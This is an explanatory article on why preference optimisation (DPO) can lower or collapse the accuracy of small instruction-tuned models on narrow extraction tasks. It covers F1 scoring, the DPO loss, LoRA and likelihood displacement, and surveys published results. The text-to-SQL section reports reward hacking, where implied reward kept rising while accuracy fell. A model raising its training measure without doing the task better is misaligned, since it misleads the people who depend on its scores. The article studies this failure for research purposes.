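# Why preference optimisation can collapse the performance of small instruction-tuned models on narrow extraction tasks

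## Extraction tasks, their scores, and how preference optimisation works

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example has an input, a better answer and a worse one, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Developers adopted it for open-ended writing such as dialogue and summaries, where people often find it easier to judge between two answers than to write a good one (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). Teams now also use it on extraction tasks, in which a model must return specified items from a text, such as drug names or section headings, often in a fixed format. It often helps on these tasks, but it can also lower accuracy by several points, and it has occasionally left a model that extracts almost nothing.

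The models concerned are small, mostly with 1 to 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), and anyone can download their weights, so one institution can run and train them on its own machines. Privacy is a common reason for choosing them. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) built a system that extracts 19 kinds of item from dental notes containing protected health information, without sending any text outside the institution.

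### An example task

One of those 19 kinds is "medication taken". The definition covers medicines that the patient takes now, has on prescription for home use or took in the past. It leaves out medicines that a clinician merely recommends, and allergies form a category of their own. Here is an invented sentence of the sort such notes contain:

> Takes metformin and lisinopril daily, allergic to penicillin, advised to try ibuprofen for soreness.

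The correct list is *metformin, lisinopril*. A model that picks up every drug name returns an over-long list that includes an allergy and a recommendation: *metformin, lisinopril, penicillin, ibuprofen*. A model can also return an empty list, which means the sentence names no medicine the patient takes.

The empty answer is wrong here, but in general it is a valid output. Chuang and colleagues instructed their models to return an empty list whenever a sentence contained no target item, and most sentences contained none. In some notes, only one sentence contained the target item and roughly 167 did not. A model that always returned an empty list would be right about nearly all of those sentences, but it would be useless to the clinic because it would miss every target item.

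### Precision, recall and F1

For that reason extraction studies count items and not sentences. Precision (P) is the share of returned items that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of correct items that the model returned. Suppose a set of notes contains 100 correct items, and a model returns 80 items, of which 60 are right. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75 and its recall is 60/100 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

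F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = 0.90/1.35 = 0.67

On the invented sentence, the overlong list has 0.50 precision, 1.00 recall and an F1 of 0.67. The empty answer has 0 recall and therefore an F1 of 0.

Scoring also requires a rule for when a returned item matches a correct one. Chuang and colleagues accepted a match when the two were at least 80% similar according to a string-comparison function, so "metformin 500 mg" would count as "metformin". A stricter rule would give lower scores for the same output, so F1 values from different studies are hard to compare directly.

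When a task involves several kinds of item, its scores can be averaged in two ways. A micro average pools all the items and computes one score, so common kinds dominate it. A macro average computes a score for each kind and takes the unweighted mean, so a rare kind counts as much as a common one. The dental test set holds 1,122 mentions of systemic conditions and 9 of race. Over those two kinds alone, a model that found every condition but no mention of race would have a micro recall of 0.99 and a macro recall of 0.50.

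F1 has a ceiling that depends on recall alone. For a given recall, F1 rises as precision rises, and precision cannot exceed 1, so:

F1 ≤ 2R/(1 + R)

At a recall of 0.60, F1 can be at most 0.75. At a recall of 0.01, it can be at most 0.02/1.01, just under 0.02, however high the precision. One of the dental models ended up at about this level after preference optimisation. A model can therefore have an F1 near zero even when most of its few answers are right.

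### Tokens and the probability of an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the input and the tokens before it. In the notation of Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, where π stands for the model, x for the input and y for an answer of n tokens:

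π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ|x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

If an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.90, the probability of the whole answer is their product, about 0.62. Training software works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithms of the four probabilities add up to −0.485, the logarithm of that product.

The output depends on how the software picks tokens from these probabilities. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. In extraction, one early token can then determine whether the list contains anything. If the token that begins an item has probability 0.55 and the token that closes the list has 0.45, the model returns an item. If further training moves these to 0.49 and 0.51, it returns an empty list. A modest shift in probability, repeated over many sentences, can therefore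 change recall by a very large amount.

### From instruction-tuned model to preference pairs

A team usually starts from an instruction-tuned model, which its developer has already trained on a very large body of text and then on instructions paired with good responses. Such a model can attempt an extraction task from a written description. Some developers also apply their own preference optimisation before release, as happened with two of the models in the dental study, both from the OLMo-2 family.

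The team usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example inputs with their correct answers. SFT raises the sum of the log-probabilities of the correct tokens. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to write extracted facts as structured records. They included only the answer tokens in the sum, so the models learned to produce records rather than reproduce their instructions. Every term in the sum pushes the model directly towards a correct answer, but SFT gives it no examples of mistakes.

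Preference optimisation trains the model on wrong answers as well as right ones. A preference pair consists of an input x, a chosen answer y+ and a rejected answer y−. In the original method, the SFT model writes two answers and a person marks the better one. Extraction teams already have the right answer, so they tend to skip the human judgement. Chuang and colleagues found that their models returned too many items after SFT. To correct this, they built pairs with the dentists' annotation as the chosen answer and the SFT model's own wrong output as the rejected one. Fodeh and colleagues made some of their rejected answers by editing the correct one, deleting a record to imitate under-extraction or adding a false one to imitate over-extraction. For the sentence about metformin, a pair aimed at over-extraction would use the two-drug list as the chosen answer and the four-drug list as the rejected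 one.

### LoRA and QLoRA

Both stages can adjust every weight in the model, but small teams seldom have enough memory for that. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a frozen matrix W₀, giving W₀ + BA, and training changes only B and A. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16 (the width of the thin matrices, and the value in the dental study), B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

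B starts at zero, so at the first step the model with its add-on behaves exactly like the model without it.

QLoRA goes further by compressing the frozen weights, typically to 4 bits each, while keeping the add-on at 16 bits. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, with no loss of performance against 16-bit training in their tests. The saving applies to training, but *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the method has to expand the weights again when the finished model runs.

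Both techniques limit which parameters can change, but neither alters the training objective. The loss (the quantity that training tries to minimise) still determines the direction of those changes.

### The DPO loss

Before 2023, preference optimisation usually took two steps. A team first trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, combines these steps into one.

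The derivation is short. Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y, πref the starting model, and β the weight on the penalty. The model that best balances reward against penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to πref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

so any model, compared with its starting point, implies a reward. A standard model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model, takes the probability that people prefer y+ to y− as σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)). The unknown term is the same for both answers and cancels in the subtraction. Fitting the rest to the recorded preferences gives the loss for one pair:

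−log σ( β [ log πθ(y+|x)/πref(y+|x) − log πθ(y−|x)/πref(y−|x) ] )

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the input, y+ the chosen answer and y− the rejected answer.
- πθ is the model in training, and θ stands for the weights that training may change.
- πref is the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model.
- log is the natural logarithm. Each of the two log terms is positive if the answer has become more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if it has become less likely.
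- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = ½.
- β controls how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference model.

*Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide from Thinking Machines, a company that sells model training, recommends starting with β = 0.1. At the first step, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. The loss is therefore −log σ(0) = ln 2, or 0.693, for every pair and every β. In a training log that Thinking Machines published, the loss is still close to that value after 8% of the run, at 0.684.

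Suppose the reference model gave the chosen answer a probability of 0.20 and the rejected answer 0.40, and training has moved them to 0.30 and 0.20. The first log term is ln 1.5 = 0.405, and the second is ln 0.5 = −0.693. Their difference is 1.099, and β times that is 0.110. Since σ(0.110) = 0.527, the loss has fallen to −ln 0.527 = 0.640.

A lower β lets the model drift much further before the loss stops pushing it strongly to change. For σ to reach 0.9, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's must grow by a factor of 9 raised to the power 1/β, which is 81 at β = 0.5 and about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1.

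That pressure comes from the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters. Rafailov and colleagues showed that each step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The size of the push depends on a weight, which is largest when the model still assigns relatively more probability to the rejected answer than the reference model does. The weight shrinks as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one, but it never reaches zero. When the researchers left the weight out, the language model could degenerate.

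### What a difference leaves open

*TLRS-DPO* (2026) writes the same four terms in another order, which makes one property of the loss easier to see:

[log πθ(y+|x) − log πθ(y−|x)] − [log πref(y+|x) − log πref(y−|x)]

The second bracket never changes, because the reference model is frozen. Training can lower the loss only by widening the first bracket, the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. It can widen that gap by raising the chosen answer. It can also do so while both answers fall, provided the rejected one falls faster. With the numbers from the worked example:

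| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
| Chosen answer rises | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.640 |
| Both answers fall | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.833 | 0.640 |

The last two rows have the same loss, but in the bottom row the correct answer's probability has halved, and five-sixths of the total probability is now on answers outside the pair. In an extraction task, the empty answer may be one of them. The loss does not require the chosen answer to become more likely, and Razin and colleagues note that in practice it often becomes less likely.

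Training logs still show the two halves of the difference separately. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a common training library, defines a logged "reward" for each answer as β times its log term. The chosen answer's reward is +0.04 in the middle row and −0.07 in the bottom row, while the margin between chosen and rejected is 0.11 in both.

IPO (identity preference optimisation) often comes up alongside DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. DPO keeps widening the gap between two answers when one always wins, as the annotated answer does in extraction, so IPO uses a squared error to pull the gap towards a fixed target. The target limits the gap but not each answer's own probability. In the paper's example with three possible answers and pairs that cover only two, infinitely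 many models minimise the loss, and they differ in how much probability they give the third answer.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that needs no preference pairs. The model samples a group of answers to each input, and a reward model or a scoring rule grades them. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The group average replaces the second network that older methods train to predict scores, which saves memory. For extraction tasks, the grade can be F1.

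## What preference optimisation has gained and lost on extraction and similar tasks

Adding DPO after SFT on an extraction task usually changes the score by about a point, more often up than down. Some models lose several points, and a few collapse, meaning they keep only a small fraction of their earlier score or become useless for the task. A one-point change may be due to chance, but a collapse is far too large for that.

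### Small gains on extraction

In *MeXtract*, Alyafeai, Al-Shaibani and Ghanem (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to fill in a structured record about a scientific paper, with fields such as year, licence and link. They began with SFT on 1,889 papers annotated by a much larger model, Kimi K2, and continued with DPO on 939 preference pairs. DPO raised the average F1 over their test papers, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 63.69 to 64.40 at 0.5 billion parameters, from 68.63 to 69.66 at 1.5 billion and from 73.06 to 73.23 at 3 billion. SFT had contributed far more, raising the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 57.16 to 73.06.

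The rejected answers in those pairs had format errors: broken JSON, Markdown in place of JSON, lists that were too long, or values outside the permitted range. Format affects the score because the researchers substituted an empty record whenever a model failed three times to produce a usable one. A model that breaks the format less often can therefore gain F1 without getting better at finding the facts. *RL-Struct* (2025) also used pairs of valid and invalid outputs, and reports that DPO beat SFT on structural accuracy, reaching 82.5%, while GRPO reached 89.7%.

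An earlier project built its pairs from errors of content as well. In *ADELIE*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on 83,585 extraction examples mixed with general instructions. They then sampled five answers per input from the trained model and ranked them by BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the annotated answer. The lowest-ranked answer became the rejected one. The chosen answer was the annotation in about 70% of the 9,985 pairs and the model's highest-ranked answer in the rest.

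The tests used datasets left out of training. After the preference stage, average F1 on tasks with fixed categories rose from 34.5 to 35.5 with no worked examples in the prompt, and from 42.6 to 42.7 with four. Within the four-example average, event detection rose from 38.1 to 39.7, but named-entity recognition, the task most like listing drug names, fell from 39.0 to 37.9.

*Combining Constrained and Unconstrained Decoding via Boosting* (Šakota and West, 2025) reports a much larger gain from using DPO to adapt a model trained on synthetic text to real text. The model, BoostIE, extracts facts as triplets of subject, relation and object, all of which must exist in a knowledge base. To build the preference data, Šakota and West ran two older extraction models on about 600 Wikipedia passages and had GPT-4 pick the better answer for each. They discarded any passage for which neither answer was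 good.

On 50 other Wikipedia passages, annotated by hand, micro F1 rose from 19.3 to 34.9. With so few passages, the 95% intervals are wide (roughly 9 to 29 and 23 to 47) and overlap, although the intervals for macro F1 do not. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from comparing answers, because SFT on the chosen answers would have exposed the model to real text too.

On 10,000 synthetic texts like those in its original training data, BoostIE's micro F1 barely changed, from 52.35 to 52.28. A rise in precision from 57.2 to 59.5 offset a fall in recall from 48.2 to 46.7. The model extracted fewer items, but a larger share of them were correct.

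### Clinical tasks with and without a clear rule

*Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared SFT with SFT followed by DPO on five clinical tasks, using Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model of similar size. None of the tasks is strictly extraction, but several have a single right answer.

The closest task was to decide whether a passage described a urinary tract infection or only white cells in the urine. SFT raised Llama 3's F1 from 0.63 to 0.98 and Mistral's from 0.73 to 0.97, which left DPO almost no room to improve them. After DPO, Llama 3 scored 0.95 and Mistral 0.97. Llama 3's drop was well within what chance could produce on 200 test cases (p = 0.55).

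DPO helped more when the criterion was harder to state. F1 for sorting patients' messages by who should reply rose from 0.58 to 0.74 for Llama 3 and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Mistral. Accuracy on open-ended medical exam questions rose from 28% to 36% for Llama 3 and from 33% to 40% for Mistral, and summaries of clinical notes improved slightly. All these gains were statistically significant.

On one task, neither method helped. The models had to diagnose the cause of low blood sodium from three laboratory values, in passages that were otherwise identical. Both models started at an F1 of 0.18. After SFT they scored 0.18 and 0.16, and after DPO they scored 0.27 and 0.16, with no significant change. A model that always gave the same one of the three diagnoses would have a macro F1 of 0.17.

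Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT is enough when a model can succeed by associating words with labels, and that training on wrong answers as well as right ones helps it learn subtler distinctions. If so, DPO should improve extraction little where an item is easy to define, and more where applying the definition takes judgement, such as distinguishing a medicine the patient takes from one a dentist only recommends. Their experiment did not test this.

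### Small losses in text-to-SQL

*Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the result of applying the same recipe to each of ten models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. The task was text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. A query has to be as exact as an extraction record, since one wrong column name can make it wrong. The researchers counted a query as correct only if running it returned the same result as the reference query.

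The researchers first trained each model with SFT on the 9,428 training questions of the Bird benchmark. Each SFT model then wrote 16 queries per training question, and the researchers used the databases to check which were right. For every question with both right and wrong queries, they paired one of each at random. This gave roughly 1,500 to 2,500 pairs per model, all made from queries that model had written.

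DPO lowered greedy accuracy on 1,534 test questions in six of the ten models. The losses ranged from 0.1 points (one or two questions) to 1.3 points (about 20 questions). The other four models gained 0.2 to 0.8 points.

The results depended on the decoding method. When the researchers sampled answers according to the model's probabilities and averaged the scores over 16 attempts, all ten models improved, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. So DPO had moved probability towards correct queries overall, but greedy decoding often didn't benefit. An extraction team that decodes greedily could see a small loss from training that improves sampled answers.

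Changing the DPO settings did little, and nothing the researchers tried at this stage gained as much as 1.5 points. Qwen2.5 7B scored 58.8 after SFT and 59.0 after DPO at β = 0.1. Lowering β to 0.05 gave 57.6, and raising it to 0.2 gave 57.8. Adding the SFT loss to the DPO loss gave 60.0. KTO, a related method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, gave 59.8.

### Adding worked reasoning to the answers

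DPO had worked well in mathematics and programming, where training answers usually include the steps that lead to the result. The Bird answers contained only the final query, so Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the correct query for each training question and had it write 16 step-by-step solutions. They then repeated both training stages on these longer answers. The table gives greedy accuracy in per cent.

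| Model | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT with reasoning | SFT + DPO with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 51.8 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 55.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 59.8 | 56.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8 | 59.0 | 57.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.3 | 63.5 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 60.6 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 63.8 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 57.0 | 55.7 | 58.2 | 61.3 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 60.0 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
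| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 61.6 | 61.3 | 60.8 | 63.4 |
| CodeS 7B | 56.8 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 57.5 |
| CodeS 15B | 58.3 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 61.1 |

With reasoning, DPO improved all ten models by 0.8 to 4.5 points. Five of the models had scored lower after SFT with reasoning than after SFT without it, so part of their gain only recovered that loss. Compared with SFT without reasoning, the full procedure gained 0.7 to 4.3 points. In one extreme variant, a weak model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the reasoning for Qwen2.5 7B. SFT on that reasoning lowered accuracy to 40.9, and DPO then added 18.2 points, leaving the model only 0.3 points above its score after SFT without reasoning.

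The researchers attribute the benefit of reasoning partly to less reward hacking, in which a model raises the quantity that training measures without getting better at the task. In DPO, that quantity is the implied reward, which reflects an answer's gain in probability over the reference model. After each pass through the pairs, they sampled new queries and compared this reward with accuracy. Without reasoning, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, whereas with reasoning the two levelled off together.

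Without reasoning, DPO also lengthened the average query from 173 to 219 characters and raised the share that failed to run from 2.0% to 19.6%. This damage can be invisible in accuracy scores, because queries that fail to run and queries that return the wrong rows both count as wrong. With reasoning, the average length barely changed and the share that failed to run fell from 7.6% to 5.1%.

The other part of their explanation is that the model trained with reasoning was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a separate set of pairs, its implied reward ranked the right answer above the wrong one more often. Its accuracy hardly depended on β, ranging from 61.6 to 61.9 across the three values they tried.

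All these diagnostic tests used one model, Qwen2.5 7B, on one benchmark, and that model was among the four that had gained slightly without reasoning. The tests show that signs of reward hacking appeared in one condition but not the other. It is still a conjecture that reward hacking caused the losses in the six models that got worse.

In the main comparison, the SFT set also grew sixteenfold and the average answer went from 44 tokens to 404, so reasoning was not the only thing that changed. The rival explanation that GPT-4o-mini had passed on a superior skill looks weak, because the model scored at most 55.3 on the benchmark, below Qwen2.5 7B after SFT, and DPO also improved accuracy when Qwen models of three sizes wrote the reasoning.

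*BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Gupta, Kumar and Sinha, 2026) reports a similar pattern in classification, with Qwen2.5 7B trained to decide whether a social media post was polarising. DPO cut macro F1 from 0.781 to 0.699 for a version that gave only a label, but raised it from 0.771 to 0.789 for a version that wrote a structured justification first. Both versions trained on preference pairs designed for the second, so the label-only model was trained on answers in a style it had not learned to write. That mismatch could account for its lower score.

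For extraction, the remedy is promising but untested in these studies. Copying a drug name from a sentence takes fewer steps than linking three database tables, so the reasoning may help less. Answers nine times as long would also slow down a system that processes every sentence of every record.

### Losses on neighbouring tasks

Gupta and colleagues also found that preference optimisation improved performance with a small set of pairs but reduced it with a larger one. Their SFT model missed many polarising posts, so they ranked a false alarm above a miss when they built the pairs. Training on 330 filtered pairs raised F1 from 0.780 to 0.789. Training on all 721 candidates, including the duplicates and pairs of very unequal length that the filter removed, lowered it to 0.764. Misses fell from 158 to 64, as intended, but false alarms doubled from 137 to 274. The larger set was also lower in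 quality, so its size may not be the only cause of the drop.

Other results are mixed. In *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B had a macro F1 of 69.5 with SFT and 68.4 with DPO. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) covers tool calling, where a model must supply the details that software needs. After DPO, an 8-billion-parameter model did 17% better than its SFT version at handling those details but 10% worse on relevance. A 3.1-billion-parameter model improved on every measure. Both models did badly when they had DPO without SFT first.

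*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) reports the widest gap between DPO and SFT on an extraction task. Models received two accounts of the same event and had to copy out the statements on which the accounts agreed, those on which they conflicted, and those that appeared in only one. Hossain and Karmaker trained four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of statement, using DPO in place of SFT. DPO scored below SFT in all 16 comparisons, and in four of them it also scored below the same model with a good prompt and no training. For conflicting statements, Qwen3 8B had an F1 of 22.7 with prompting, 18.6 with DPO and 50.8 with SFT.

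Hossain and Karmaker suggest that a pair gives a weak signal when its two answers differ in only a few items. Their DPO runs also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) 40 times smaller than their SFT runs. The result is a strong reason not to skip SFT on a task like this, but it does not show what DPO would have done to the SFT models. Skipping SFT does not always hurt performance this much. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) found that a much smaller model, about the size of GPT-2, could match SFT with DPO alone when the pairs closely mirrored the supervised task.

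### From a few lost points to a collapse

Researchers use the word "collapse" inconsistently. Gupta and colleagues apply it to the fall from 0.781 to 0.699, a serious regression, but one that left the model usable, with nine-tenths of its earlier score. In the dental study by Chuang and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B collapsed in the narrower sense: DPO cut its micro F1 from 0.604 to 0.020 and its macro F1 from 0.622 to 0.035.

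Models in the same study responded very differently to the same procedure. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model rose from 0.666 to 0.714 in micro F1 and from 0.554 to 0.646 in macro F1, a larger gain than any in the MeXtract or ADELIE comparisons.

A loss of a point or two may well have a different cause from a collapse. In text-to-SQL, the models still answered more than half of the questions correctly after DPO, and changing the training data turned the small losses into gains. Nobody has shown that the same change would prevent a collapse.

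### Why nobody can state a rate of collapse

Six of ten models lost accuracy after DPO in the text-to-SQL study. All ten shared a benchmark, a method of building pairs and nearly all their settings, so the count could be very different with another task or another kind of pair.

Even less has been published about collapses, because failed runs are seldom reported. A team whose score falls to almost nothing will usually correct the settings and try again, or release the SFT model and leave DPO out of the paper. Reporting only the best model from a search also hides failures. Savage and colleagues tried four learning rates and three values of β, then reported the best DPO model for each task. This is good practice for building a model, but it doesn't show how many of the other combinations failed.

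Most studies also report a single training run per model. The order of the training examples and other random choices can change the outcome, so one run is not enough to tell whether a poor result comes from the training recipe or from chance. Šakota and West give confidence intervals, but they calculate them by resampling the test texts, not by retraining the model, so the intervals leave out this variation. Even several runs can miss a rare collapse. If one run in twenty collapsed, independently of the others, there would be a 60% chance that none of the runs in a study of ten would collapse.

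Finally, researchers often remove weak models before the preference stage. Chuang and colleagues applied DPO only to models whose micro or macro F1 exceeded 0.6 after SFT. If weaker models are more fragile, such filtering makes DPO look safer than it would be without it. Yet Gemma 2 9B passed that threshold and still collapsed.

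## How preference training can make correct answers less likely

DPO often leaves the chosen answer less likely than it was before training, even though every step includes a push towards that answer. The same step also pushes the rejected answer down, and both pushes act on the same weights. If the two answers are alike, making the rejected one less likely can make the chosen one less likely too. The probability they lose then goes to another answer, which in an extraction task could be the empty list.

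### The two halves of the gradient

Let u stand for everything inside σ in the DPO loss, so that the loss for one pair is −log σ(u). Its slope with respect to u is −σ(−u). The reference model never changes, so u depends on the weights only through the trained model's two log-probabilities. By the chain rule, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

Δθ = ηβσ(−u) × [∇log πθ(y+|x) − ∇log πθ(y−|x)]

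The symbol ∇ marks a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises a quantity fastest. The first term in the brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected one. Both terms are multiplied by βσ(−u), which equals β/2 at the start of training.

Each term also moves the other answer. Write g+ and g− for the two gradients. For a small step, an answer's log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with Δθ. (The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive when they point in broadly the same direction.) Leaving out the common factor ηβσ(−u), the changes are:

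- chosen answer: g+·g+ − g+·g−
- rejected answer: g+·g− − g−·g−
- gap between them: (g+ − g−)·(g+ − g−)

The gap cannot shrink, because the inner product of a vector with itself is never negative. But the chosen answer becomes less likely whenever g+·g− is larger than g+·g+, which happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is longer. For example, with g+ = (1, 0) and g− = (2, 1), the chosen answer changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected answer by 2 − 5 = −3. The gap widens by 2 and the loss falls, although both answers have become less likely.

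### Where the lost probability goes

If the combined probability of the two answers falls, answers outside the pair must become more likely, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports observing this shift in experiments. Razin and colleagues introduced the term likelihood displacement for cases where training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on pairs that the model had not trained on.

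Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. An open-ended question has many good answers, so probability lost by one may well go to another. The researchers note that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct. Extraction is closer to mathematics because it also has few correct answers, although a lenient scoring rule helps a little, since a list in a different order may still count as correct.

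### Which answer gains

The last step of a language model's computation explains where the probability goes. The model condenses the text so far into a hidden state h, a vector that often has thousands of entries. Each token z in the vocabulary has an output vector W_z of the same length, called its unembedding. The token's score is the inner product W_z·h. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

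Suppose that each answer is a single token. The gradient of log π(z|x) with respect to h is W_z minus the average of all output vectors, weighted by their tokens' probabilities. DPO subtracts the rejected token's gradient from the chosen token's. The average appears in both, so it cancels, and training moves h along

W_y+ − W_y−

Moving the hidden state by s × (W_y+ − W_y−) changes the score of any token z by s × W_z·(W_y+ − W_y−). The token whose output vector lies furthest in that direction gains the most, even if it appears in no preference pair. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so a token, including the chosen one, becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average change across all tokens.

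Razin and colleagues turned this into a theorem about when the chosen token loses probability. Its log-probability changes at a rate that is lower, and possibly negative, the larger this sum is:

W_y+·W_y− + Σ π(z|x) × W_z·(W_y+ − W_y−)

where the sum runs over all tokens outside the pair. The first term is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar output vectors. The second is large when tokens that the model already finds likely lie in the direction of the update.

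The proof simplifies training by considering a single preference pair, treating the hidden state as freely adjustable, and assuming an infinitely small learning rate. It gives the rate of change at one moment and doesn't predict where a whole run will end.

Training can also change the output vectors, and this part of the update always favours the chosen token. Razin and colleagues proved that if only the output vectors change and the hidden state stays fixed, a single-token chosen answer never loses probability. The risk of such a loss therefore comes from changes to the hidden state. The formula suggests that a LoRA run with frozen output vectors lacks a source of protection, though the theorem does not quantify the effect in practice.

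### A constructed example with three answers

The following numbers are invented to show the mechanism. Suppose a model can give only three answers to the sentence about metformin, and treat each whole answer as if it were one token. The correct list is the chosen answer and the over-long list is the rejected one. The output vectors have two entries:

- correct list: (1, 0.5)
- over-long list: (1, 0)
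- empty answer: (0, 2)

The vectors for the two lists have the same first entry because both lists name the drugs that the patient takes. Subtracting the over-long list's vector from the correct list's leaves (0, 0.5), so training pushes the hidden state along (0, 1). A push of size s raises the correct list's score by 0.5s and the empty answer's by 2s, and doesn't change the over-long list's score.

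| Size of push | Correct list | Over-long list | Empty answer | Correct ÷ over-long | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 1.5 | 0.668 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 2.4 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 4.0 | 0.621 |

With each row of the table, the loss falls and the preference for the correct list over the over-long one grows. At first, training does what the team wanted. After a push of 1, the correct list has become more likely than the over-long list, and greedy decoding would return it. After a push of about 1.5, the empty answer becomes the most likely, so greedy decoding returns nothing, and further training makes the problem worse.

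The result depends on where the empty answer's vector lies. If it were (0, −2) instead of (0, 2), the same training would have made the empty answer less likely and the correct list more likely. Two models with different output vectors could therefore respond in opposite ways to the same pairs. The example doesn't show how the vectors of a real extraction model are arranged.

### Training "No" over "Never"

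Razin and colleagues observed the same kind of shift in real models with single-token answers. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say something like it. After a short round of SFT, they ran DPO for 100 steps on one prompt with one pair of answers, such as "No" preferred over "Never". They repeated this with ten randomly chosen prompts for each pair. They reported only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, so unstable training cannot explain the results.

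| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "No"; forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "No"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "Yes" |
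| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "Sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The figures are averages of the largest fall between any two steps of a run, so they may overstate the change from the start of the run to the end.

The chosen token became less likely in every row, but how much harm this did depended on the pair. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, like "Yes" and "No", the lost probability went to variants of the chosen token, such as the same word in lower case or with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, much of the lost probability could go to tokens that meant the opposite. The theory's explanation is that output vectors tend to encode meaning, so those for "No" and "Never" probably share a component for negation. Subtracting one vector from the other removes much of that component, and what remains may point towards "Yes". Consistent with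 this, the researchers found that, for all these models and pairs, the larger part of the difference vector was at right angles to the chosen token's vector.

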